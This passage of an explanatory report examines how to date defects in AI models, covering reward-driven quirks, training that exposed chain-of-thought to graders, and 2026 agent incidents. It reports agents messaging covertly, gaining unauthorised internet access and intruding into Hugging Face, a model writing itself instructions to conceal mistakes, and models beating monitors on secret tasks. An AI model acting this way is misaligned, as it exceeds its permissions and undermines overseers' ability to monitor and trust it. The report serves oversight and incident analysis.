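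Staff and users noticed a much bigger rise with GPT-5.4, whose system card (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026) OpenAI published on 5 March. This time the company broke down the traffic by the personality users selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out that the word would have spread more evenly if it had simply become fashionable on the internet.

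Engineers then looked for the change in training. They compared the model's training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

This explained the Nerdy responses but not the one-third of mentions that came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore measured how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy system prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the model learned the habit under one prompt and carried it over to others. OpenAI also described how the habit could grow over successive rounds of training. The reward favours a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model produces more such answers, and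 engineers then use some of them as examples for further training. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but mentions rose again because its training had started before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, noticed the mentions immediately, and the company added an instruction to prevent them.

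An engineer who bisected this history using live traffic could easily have wrongly marked GPT-5.4 as good and dated the habit from GPT-5.5, because the last week of March would have looked much better than the first. Retiring a personality does not change a model's weights, so a fixed set of prompts run with the old Nerdy instructions would probably have produced the goblins again.

OpenAI's evidence supports a range of affected versions that begins with GPT-5.1, though the references to goblins may have started earlier. Running the same prompts on GPT-5 and its predecessors could have reduced that doubt. The test would hardly have been worth the effort for goblins, but if the reward had favoured unsafe doses, people who had used the earlier models would have had good reason to ask for it.

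### Reasoning that the reward could see

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers therefore try to keep it from affecting the reward, the score that reinforces some behaviours during training and discourages others. If the scoring program receives the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its score.

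On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of the training episodes (attempts at a task) for Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which customers were already using. Opus 4.6 dates from February, so the version range began about two months before the disclosure. Anthropic gave no percentage for the two older models and did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

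The AI safety group Redwood Research criticized Anthropic's processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), pointing out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier one had exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. It guessed that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. It estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch such errors before training should have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood also suggested an automatic test in which engineers alter only the reasoning in a sample and see whether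 the reward changes.

Despite the criticism, Redwood Research praised Anthropic for disclosing the error. It also accepted that the company's safety assessment did not rely much on readable reasoning, and that the lapse was therefore weak evidence of how careful the company was in other areas.

Anthropic's next Risk Report widened the range. The company published it on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it covers events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimates of how much of each model's training the exposed reasoning affected:

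| Model | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more of these leaks after believing that almost all were gone, conceding much of Redwood's complaint about process. A developer should treat a published version range as provisional, since this one gained several models in four months.

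However, the figures weaken one part of the criticism. At 8%, or even 5.1%, a check of 100 random episodes would almost certainly have included an exposed one. At the 0.2% that Anthropic now gives for Opus 4.6, the chance is only 18%, and an engineer would need to check about 1,500 episodes for a 95% chance. (The April and August figures may not be directly comparable, since the August ones cover only episodes that Anthropic later trained on.) So a brief manual check would very probably have caught the error in Mythos Preview but probably not in Opus 4.6, where Redwood's automatic test would have been the better safeguard.

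OpenAI found a similar error in its own training and described it in 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Redwood Research saw a draft and discussed it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when a grader (a language model that helps to set the reward) is shown the model's reasoning, and had used it to scan earlier training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the error had also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. A scan like this can identify the range of affected versions from training records alone.

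The same review gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 together, although Anthropic had given it only for Mythos Preview. By the August estimate, that figure is 40 times too high for Opus 4.6. A developer that publishes a range of versions should give a rate for each one, because readers will otherwise tend to apply the highest rate to all of them.

### Whether a flaw in training is a flaw in the model

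A mistake in training may not affect the model's behavior. One objection to dating defects from training records is therefore that developers would warn people who use versions without the defect.

OpenAI's investigation gives this objection some support. According to Redwood Research's account of it, seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected. Repeating the training gives better evidence than comparing successive releases, which differ in many ways, because a repeat can change just one thing. It also takes far more work, and OpenAI did not do it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

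Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The rest was about rare behaviour. If the model revealed a harmful aim in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the aim while everything OpenAI measured stayed the same. The reviewer put the probability that the error had hidden something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

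Sometimes a defect clearly affects behaviour. thezvi quotes another case from Anthropic's August report, in which a dataset was meant to teach a model to admit bad behaviour. The examples already contained the bad behaviour, and because of a bug the model learned to imitate it as well as confess it. At that early stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue from harmful text that someone had put into its answer. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before it used the faulty dataset, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the new run. It did not need a public version range because it had caught the bug before release and could return to an earlier stage.

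The objection is right that a training record cannot prove a defect, but the record can narrow the search. If a faulty reward went into versions B and C but not A, engineers should re-test B and C first to see whether either has the defect. They should also test A if they can, in case they have misidentified the cause. The developer would then use the observed behaviour, not the training record, to decide which users had been exposed.

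Exposed reasoning is a harder case, because the possible defect is that the model conceals things. A model that has learned not to mention a harmful aim will produce the same clean reasoning in a re-test as a model without one, so the developer has reason to suspect the affected versions even when they pass. In April, Anthropic had one worrying result from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, the success rate had risen from about zero in earlier models to 3.8% in Mythos Preview. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitoring of that model's reasoning, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. If the company had waited for proof of changed behaviour, it could not have named any affected models in April.

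### The version range in the invented example

In the invented service, the developer keeps all three versions and re-tests them. If only C gives unsafe doses, the window runs 101 days, from C's release on 1 July to the verified repair on 10 October. If A and B also do, it starts on 1 January and lasts 282 days.

| Versions with the defect | Start date | Days affected | Unsafe answers at ten a day |
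|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 July | 101 | 1,010 |
| B and C | 1 April | 192 | 1,920 |
| A, B and C | 1 January | 282 | 2,820 |
| A and C | 1 January, with a gap from April to June | 191 | 1,910 |

Even the shortest of these is longer than the t rule's 70 days. The difference comes from July, when C was already in use but had not yet passed the August test. If the defect is in the weights, about 310 people received an unsafe answer that month, and the t rule leaves all of them out.

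Bisection would miss the case in the last row. Under the usual procedure, an engineer who tested B first and found it clean would have no reason to go back and test A. The review would then leave out the 900 people who received unsafe answers between January and March.

The table is based on the assumption that every version has the defect at the same rate, but a re-test can measure the rates. Suppose all the unsafe answers come from one kind of question, which C gets wrong three times in ten. Ten unsafe answers a day then imply about 33 such questions a day. If A gets the question wrong only once in twenty attempts, it gave fewer than two unsafe answers a day, or about 150 over its three months. The start date is still 1 January, but the estimate of harm falls by 750 unsafe answers. To be reasonably sure of seeing A give at least one unsafe answer, the engineers would have needed about 60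 trials, compared with ten for C.

Restoring two old serving systems and agreeing on a test might take weeks, and users of C need a warning in the meantime. The developer could start the window at C's release date, which it already knows, and move the start back if A or B fails the test.

If the developer has deleted version A, nobody can re-test it. The developer can fairly leave A out if training records show that it never had the faulty data or reward. Otherwise it should count A as affected, just as a zero in a software record counts untraced versions as affected. If developers could leave out every version they had deleted, one that kept nothing would always have the shortest window. The developer may still have A's old logs, though, and a single unsafe dose recorded in February would show that A had the defect.

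## Dating from the first recorded failure

If a log from February shows that the model gave someone an unsafe dose, the defect existed in February. No calculation or re-test gives such direct evidence. Some developers might therefore treat a defect as present only from when they have evidence that it operated. The strict version of this view starts the window on the discovery date, while a looser version starts it at the earliest failure the developer finds by searching its records.

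### Why wait for a record

A customer or a court can check a recorded failure, whereas the t/2 rule often picks a day on which nothing is known to have happened. The log also shows what the user saw at the time, after any filtering, while a re-test shows what an old version does now, behind a rebuilt serving system.

Dating from the first recorded failure also starts the window when the defect is known to have caused harm. The hidden chip bug that Anthropic found in 2025 was at least eight months old when it began to corrupt answers, so nobody needed a warning about that earlier period. Investigators can also use a log to identify the people who received the bad answers, whereas the other two methods give them only a period in which to look.

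Fairness is another argument for this rule. A developer can't prove that its model never gave an unsafe answer in January. If it had to prove this or accept the blame, nearly every defect would be dated to the first release, even one introduced by last week's change to a filter. Requiring a record puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an earlier date. That is reasonable when both sides can see the evidence, but less so for a chat service, where the developer holds the logs and an injured user has, at most, a copy of one conversation.

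### The NRC's presumption

The NRC, the agency behind the t and t/2 rules, also has a rule that starts from discovery. Under its *Event Reporting Guidelines* (2013), the operator of a nuclear power plant must report a safety component that was out of service for longer than the plant's technical specifications allow, so the operator needs a date on which the fault began. When a required test, done on time, reveals a fault, the operator should presume that the fault began on the day of the test, unless the component's history, the cause of the failure or other firm evidence shows that it is older.

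The stated purpose of the presumption is to keep routine faults out of the reporting system. Suppose an operator tests a pump every 30 days and may leave it out of service for up to seven. If the pump fails the test, the fault is 30 days old under the t rule and 15 days old under the t/2 rule. Both exceed the seven-day limit, so every failed test would lead to a report. If the fault is instead presumed to date from the test, the operator can repair the pump within a week and report nothing. The NRC is not claiming that pumps tend to break on the day of the test, and its analysts would still count half or all of the interval when estimating the risk from the same pump.

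An operator can't benefit from the presumption by testing late. If a late test reveals a fault, the operator must assume that the fault began when the test was due, unless firm evidence points to another date.

The guidelines give several examples of firm evidence. In one, a 30-day test reveals a broken standby component. The operator then learns that workers assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier and that the test they ran afterwards could not have detected the mistake, so the component counts as broken for all 30 days. In another, the control panel of an emergency generator has lacked earthquake supports since the plant's construction, and the operator must report it even if someone noticed only recently. In a third, the operator samples an air filter on day 1 and receives a bad laboratory result on day 20, so the filter has been defective for at least 20 days. Similarly, an AI developer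 that saves a batch of answers in August and grades them in September should date any defect it finds in them from August at the latest.

These examples give a developer little reason to date a defect from its discovery. Like the missing earthquake supports, weights that nobody has changed since July are firm evidence that a defect in them was there from the release, so the developer would have to use the release date even under the NRC's presumption. The presumption better fits faults elsewhere in the serving system, where something may have broken on the day the fault was discovered. It could also be a sensible way to decide which of a developer's many small bugs deserve a formal report.

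### How researchers date AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors about the risks of AI. To decide whether a company had disclosed a risk beforehand, the researchers had to establish when each incident began.

The start date is the earliest date the sources give for the harm itself, such as the first crash or the first wrongful denial. The coding rules exclude the date of a system's release, unless the system's only use is harmful, as with an app that makes fake nude images. They also exclude the dates of tests, first reports, lawsuits and the discovery of flaws that nobody has exploited. If a source says only that the harm had been happening "since at least November 2019", the coder enters that month and marks it "no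 later than".

These rules date the harm, not the defect, which can be much older. One incident in the collection concerns speech recognition systems from five companies, which got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Its date is 23 March 2020, as listed in a database. Academics must have measured the gap earlier, and the systems had presumably been making the same mistakes for as long as customers had used them. An approximate date is good enough for a study of company disclosures, but it would not help a customer decide which old transcripts to correct.

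The researchers found a start date for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents and used the database date for the rest. Where they had both, the database date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases. When they used the database date for every incident, 106 incidents moved into the group whose risk the company had disclosed in advance, because the company had published a warning after the harm began but before the database date. The study's main finding did not change, but a company answering for one of those 106 incidents would have had good reason to prefer the database date.

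Developers could borrow the "no later than" label. An unsafe dose in a log from 12 August shows that the defect began no later than that day, but it may have begun earlier.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several organisations searched old records for signs that AI agents had done things their developers had not authorised. These searches show how reliable a first recorded failure is as a start date. They are much less informative about released products, because most of the agents were in training or evaluation. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analysed 18 incidents, only one of which involved a deployed system.

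OpenAI's case has the longest series of recorded events. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal server on 12 May, although the company had not enabled communication between agents in many of these runs. On 26 May an agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged activity on 27 June and that the run continued. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

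Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company as a customer the next day to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after an internal alert.

The strict form of the view depends on a clear discovery date, and this case has several possible dates. On 20 July the company understood what had happened, but one of its teams had seen the warning signs about eight weeks earlier. If discovery means the first evidence that the defect exists, the date is late May. A company free to choose would probably prefer July, and a window starting on 20 July would leave out the preceding 69 days, which began with the first message.

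The public learned about these events in roughly the reverse of the order in which they happened:

| Activity | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July |
| First message on OpenAI's internal server | 12 May | August |
| Similar agent activity in the records of a web security service | 6 March | September |

The March date came from Transluce, an AI oversight lab outside OpenAI, which examined thousands of requests that had gone through the web security service urlquery.net. It found signs of agent activity as early as 6 March, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Anyone relying on OpenAI's August account would have dated the earliest known activity more than two months later.

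Other searches found more sites and pointed to a longer period of activity. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in early September by a group of independent researchers at collusion.wiki, described about 18,000 posts by agents on an old German-language wiki. In the group's timeline, an agent first tried to edit a public wiki before the first message appeared on OpenAI's internal server. Within hours of that report, another researcher had set his own AI agent to look for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. His group then traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, quote a researcher who counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. One of the wiki researchers told Nolan (2026),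 in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the wiki group's first report.

Transluce also widened its search. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive and found more incidents on government sites. OpenAI told the Australian government in September about an incident from 18 June.

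On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during hacking tests. A later review found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount. This first search of the logs was also incomplete, even though the company was searching its own files on a matter serious enough to announce publicly.

A customer's exposure to unauthorised behaviour is a separate question from when that behaviour first appeared. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never released, and it ran without the public products' safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. A date from these logs should therefore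 not be used as the start date for a defect in ChatGPT.

### A latest possible start

In most of these searches, looking harder turned up more incidents, and sometimes earlier ones. A short calculation shows why this is likely. Suppose failures occur evenly over the T days between the start of a defect and its discovery, and a search finds k of them at random. On average, the earliest one found comes

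T/(k + 1)

days after the true start. If the search finds a single failure, it will on average be halfway through the period. If it finds nine, the earliest will on average come a tenth of the way through.

If the earliest of k recorded failures came M days before discovery, M × (1 + 1/k) is a better estimate than M of the defect's age in days at discovery. Suppose a partial search of the invented service's logs finds four unsafe doses, the earliest on 11 August, 50 days before discovery. The corrected age is 62.5 days, which puts the start at about 30 July. With 40 unsafe doses and the same earliest date, the correction would be 1.25 days.

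The correction is too small if failures were rarer at first. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication became more frequent as the run went on. Early cases of such behaviour are few and easy to miss, so the first recorded case may come long after the first actual one. OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this review, using what it learned from the incident. A developer can rarely search well for a defect before it knows what the defect looks like, so there is good reason to repeat old searches after every new finding.

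An early record can also make a defect look older than it is, if the record belongs to a different defect or to another company's model. Transluce found the same pattern of escalation in March as in the later incidents, but judged that the evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning across training runs. Of the three incidents from May and June that Transluce examined most closely, Lemieux and Abouzeid treat only two as attributed to OpenAI. If the March activity came from someone else's agents, it is not evidence of when OpenAI's models began to misbehave. The developer can therefore treat the first recorded failure as the latest possible start only after establishing that the record shows the defect in question.

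### How far back the records reach

A search can't go back further than the records. Among the sites the agents wrote to, the German wiki saved every edit longer than 64 characters and another site saved those longer than 100, so the researchers could not recover some of the deleted pages. Short first attempts, which would date the start, are probably the most likely to be lost under such rules.

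Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal server in early July, it wiped the message board. The company could still date the first message to 12 May and quotes the agent's reasoning from that day, so it had evidently kept at least some records of the training run elsewhere. A developer should copy the evidence before starting a repair, since the people doing the repair may not know that anyone will want to date the defect.

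Readers can also mistake the period a review covers for the period in which the problem existed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the Hugging Face attack by a group that tests AI models, covers 26 June to 13 July because OpenAI set those dates. Virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. METR stated these limits clearly, but a reader who saw only the transcripts could easily conclude that the behaviour began in July.

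Even within that period, the search was incomplete. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but noted that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

These records were still fairly easy to search because they came from agents at work. The invented service's logs would be full of customers' medical questions. A developer has good reason to delete such conversations after a few weeks and to restrict who can read them, as Anthropic does. But if it deletes everything after 30 days and dates defects only from its logs, it can never find a failure more than 30 days old.

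A developer has better options than keeping every conversation forever. It can suspend deletion on the day it discovers a defect, so that the oldest logs are not deleted during the investigation. It can use a program to pick out the questions about one medicine, so that staff read only those. It can also keep daily counts of the answers its filters flagged, without the text, for much longer than it keeps the conversations. The counts would not identify anyone who needs a warning, but a jump in them could date a change.

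If the oldest surviving logs already contain unsafe doses at the usual rate, the defect almost certainly began before them. The developer should then report that it began no later than the date of those logs, and use the version history or the last passed test to decide how much earlier to date it.

Many developers would search only a sample of the logs, which delays the first record further. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a monitor that read 20% of the samples during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol did not catch the model leaving itself instructions to conceal mistakes until six weeks later. If a defect causes r failures a day and the search finds each one with probability d, the first recorded failure comes an average of 1/(rd) days after the true start, with a 5% chance that the delay exceeds about 3/(rd) days.

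The invented service gives ten unsafe doses a day. If reviewers check a random 1% of conversations and recognise every unsafe dose they see, they find one every ten days on average. If their first find is from 12 August, the defect could easily have begun 30 days earlier, on 13 July. If they recognise only half of the unsafe doses, which is plausible when a wrong figure looks reasonable, that margin doubles to 60 days and starts before the release of version C.

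### The view applied to the invented example

Dating from discovery gives a window of 10 days, from 30 September to 10 October, and an estimate of 100 unsafe answers. If the defect is in version C's weights, the true number is at least 1,010, and the developer would never look for the people who received the other 910 or more.

Even the NRC's presumption would not allow the 10-day window here. The developer skipped the September run of its monthly test, so by analogy with the rule on late tests the defect would count as present from 1 September, when the test was due. The results of a log search depend on how long the developer keeps its logs:

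| Evidence for the start | Start date | Window | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 30 September | 10 days | 100 |
| Date of the skipped test | 1 September | 39 days | 390 |
| Earliest unsafe dose, with logs kept for 45 days | 16 August | 55 days | 550 |
| Earliest unsafe dose, with complete logs, if C had the defect from its release | 1 July | 101 days | 1,010 |

The 45-day search need not be very intrusive. If the unsafe doses all come from one kind of question, which users ask about 33 times a day, a program could pick out the roughly 1,500 relevant conversations from 45 million. The start date of 16 August would still be an artefact of the retention period, because at ten unsafe doses a day the search would find one on whatever day the surviving logs began.

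Complete logs can also shorten a window. Suppose the developer has kept every conversation since January, and a full search finds no unsafe dose before 14 August. At a rate of ten a day, more than six weeks without one after C's release can't be chance. Perhaps someone changed a filter or a search tool in mid-August, or users began to word their questions differently. If the developer dated the defect from C's release, it would overestimate the number of people it needs to find by about 440.

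## Whether an unchanged model can become defective after release

A model's weights do not degrade over time the way an idle pump can corrode, but the answers users receive also depend on the serving system and the question, and either can change while the weights stay the same. A defect discovered after release therefore may not date from training, and finding the first release that contained it may not be enough to date it.

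### Presence as a rate in stated conditions

Most defects in a language model are a matter of degree. The invented model states an unsafe dose in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a model that most people would call sound might do so in 1 of every 100 million. Calling a defect present must therefore mean that it occurs at or above some rate under conditions of use the developer has stated.

Let W be the weights, S the serving system and x a request. Write q(x; W, S) for the probability that request x leads to an unsafe answer, and D(x) for the share of all requests that are x. The failure rate on day t is then

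r(t) = Σₓ D(x) × q(x; Wₜ, Sₜ).

The defect is present on day t if r(t) is at or above a threshold τ, and its start date is the first day when this is true.

Much of the disagreement about unchanged models is over whether D should stay fixed. If the developer holds D fixed, for example by always using the same set of questions, an unchanged model in an unchanged serving system has a constant failure rate, and any defect in it dates from its release. If D changes with what people actually ask, the failure rate can cross the threshold after release without any change to the model or the serving system.

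Suppose that version C's weights and serving system never change, and that it gets one kind of question wrong three times in ten. At first few people ask that question, but it becomes more common:

| Month | Such questions a day | Unsafe answers a day | Rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| August | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| September | 33 | 10 | 10 |

The start date is 1 July with a threshold of 0.5 per million, 1 August with 2 per million, and 1 September with 5 per million. The highest threshold leaves out about 120 people who received an unsafe dose in July and August.

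The stated conditions have to cover settings as well as questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of a small open model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. The model could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, it answered a set of safety questions much like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Its answers differed noticeably only when the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched reasoning off without changing the weights, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

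Kaplan caused this defect on purpose, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary products contain a defect hidden in the same way. But operators do turn reasoning down to save time and money, and Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding product in March 2026. If a developer lowered the reasoning effort of a model like Kaplan's on 1 September, the defect would date from training if judged under the new setting, and from 1 September if judged under the settings customers had at each time.

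In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations and found that the form of the question biased the answers in all of them. Huang counts the model version, the form of the request and the serving date as part of the system being measured. A developer that states a failure rate should record all three.

### New weights under an old name

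The simplest way a seemingly unchanged model can become defective is that the provider replaces it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as any change that materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. The name deepseek-chat, which customers have used since May 2024 to reach models from the developer DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer might say that deepseek-chat went wrong in the eighth month, while the developer would say that one release was defective from its first day. Both would date the defect to the day the name began to point to that release.

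Customers often can't find out which day that was. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI developers on their public documents and standard API access. Eight published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents. A customer who saved that code with every answer could later match each answer to an exact version.

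Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, while studying how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two OpenAI models and graded the replies. Tests of the same API name two months apart gave opposite results. OpenAI can move that name to a new version, so new weights are a plausible cause, but outsiders can't tell when in those two months the change happened.

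The same study found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the API, even though OpenAI offers the API model name used in the test for evaluating the website's model. A developer that tests through the API to date a ChatGPT defect could therefore be dating the behaviour of a different product.

A developer can compare consecutive versions directly. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, defines behavioural drift between versions t and t+1 as

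Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where x is a request drawn from the stated conditions and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. As *RADE* points out, this measure cannot pick up a change in what an answer contains. If version B states a safe dose and version C an unsafe one, both have answered, and the drift is zero. The developer would have to record "safe answer" and "unsafe answer" as separate outcomes. The unsafe rate then cannot have changed by more than the drift. Even so, two versions that differ on only 1 request in 10,000 could hide a defect ten times as common as the one in the invented service.

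### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

When the weights stay the same and the serving system changes, the natural start date is the day of the change. The best-documented case is the set of infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Earlier sections used two of them as examples. Anthropic found three:

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
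| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Servers produced stray characters and broken code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure | 2 September |
| Servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | No figure | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

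The routing fault began later on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, through which Anthropic also sells Claude. On Bedrock, misrouting began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, it lasted from 27 August to 16 September and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. If the defect is dated from when at least 0.1% of requests are misrouted, it starts on 5 August overall, on 12 August on Bedrock, and never on Vertex AI. If the threshold is 1%, it starts around 29 August overall, when a change in load balancing made the misrouting worse, and never on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

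These figures are shares of requests, and the share of users affected was much larger. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding product, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A few users therefore had bad service for hours while most noticed nothing, and the average rate understated how badly those few were affected.

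The second fault came from a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely belonged, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third is the bug that a workaround had hidden since December 2024. The workaround was for a different problem. Some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they sometimes gave different results for the most probable next word, and that word was dropped. Anthropic's account dates the change that exposed the bug to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which is a serious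 obstacle to any method that depends on re-testing.

Nothing was wrong with the weights in any of the three cases. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so an engineer who assumed a fault in the model would have started the window at release, more than two months too early. The company's usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the live service, which would also give engineers more recent passed tests from which to date a defect.

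Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September. The technical account gives 18 September as the date the routing fix was completed on Bedrock, so a Bedrock customer should use the later date as the end of the window.

### Detecting changes that nobody announced

A customer without access to the provider's records has to look for changes from outside, which is difficult partly because a model's output can vary even when the model hasn't changed. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that code written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next, and suggests that the infrastructure had changed without notice.

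The comparison in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) was small and manual, though, and chance could explain the result. If such code fails the check one time in five on any given day, a pass followed by a failure will happen 16% of the time. Kaplan makes the same point about a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each figure came from 1,000 answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

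*Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether answers collected at two times, or from two providers, could have come from the same distribution. This takes many long answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which sends the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word) and reads the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests.

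To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models, some with only one step of extra training. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Their method scored 0.915, and model equality testing scored 0.670. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 with their method, instead of $146.

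They then watched 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. No provider confirmed any. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. That is just under one suspected change per endpoint per year. At that rate, if a customer discovered a defect after nine months, there would be a roughly even chance that something had changed in the meantime. But the rate varied widely, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

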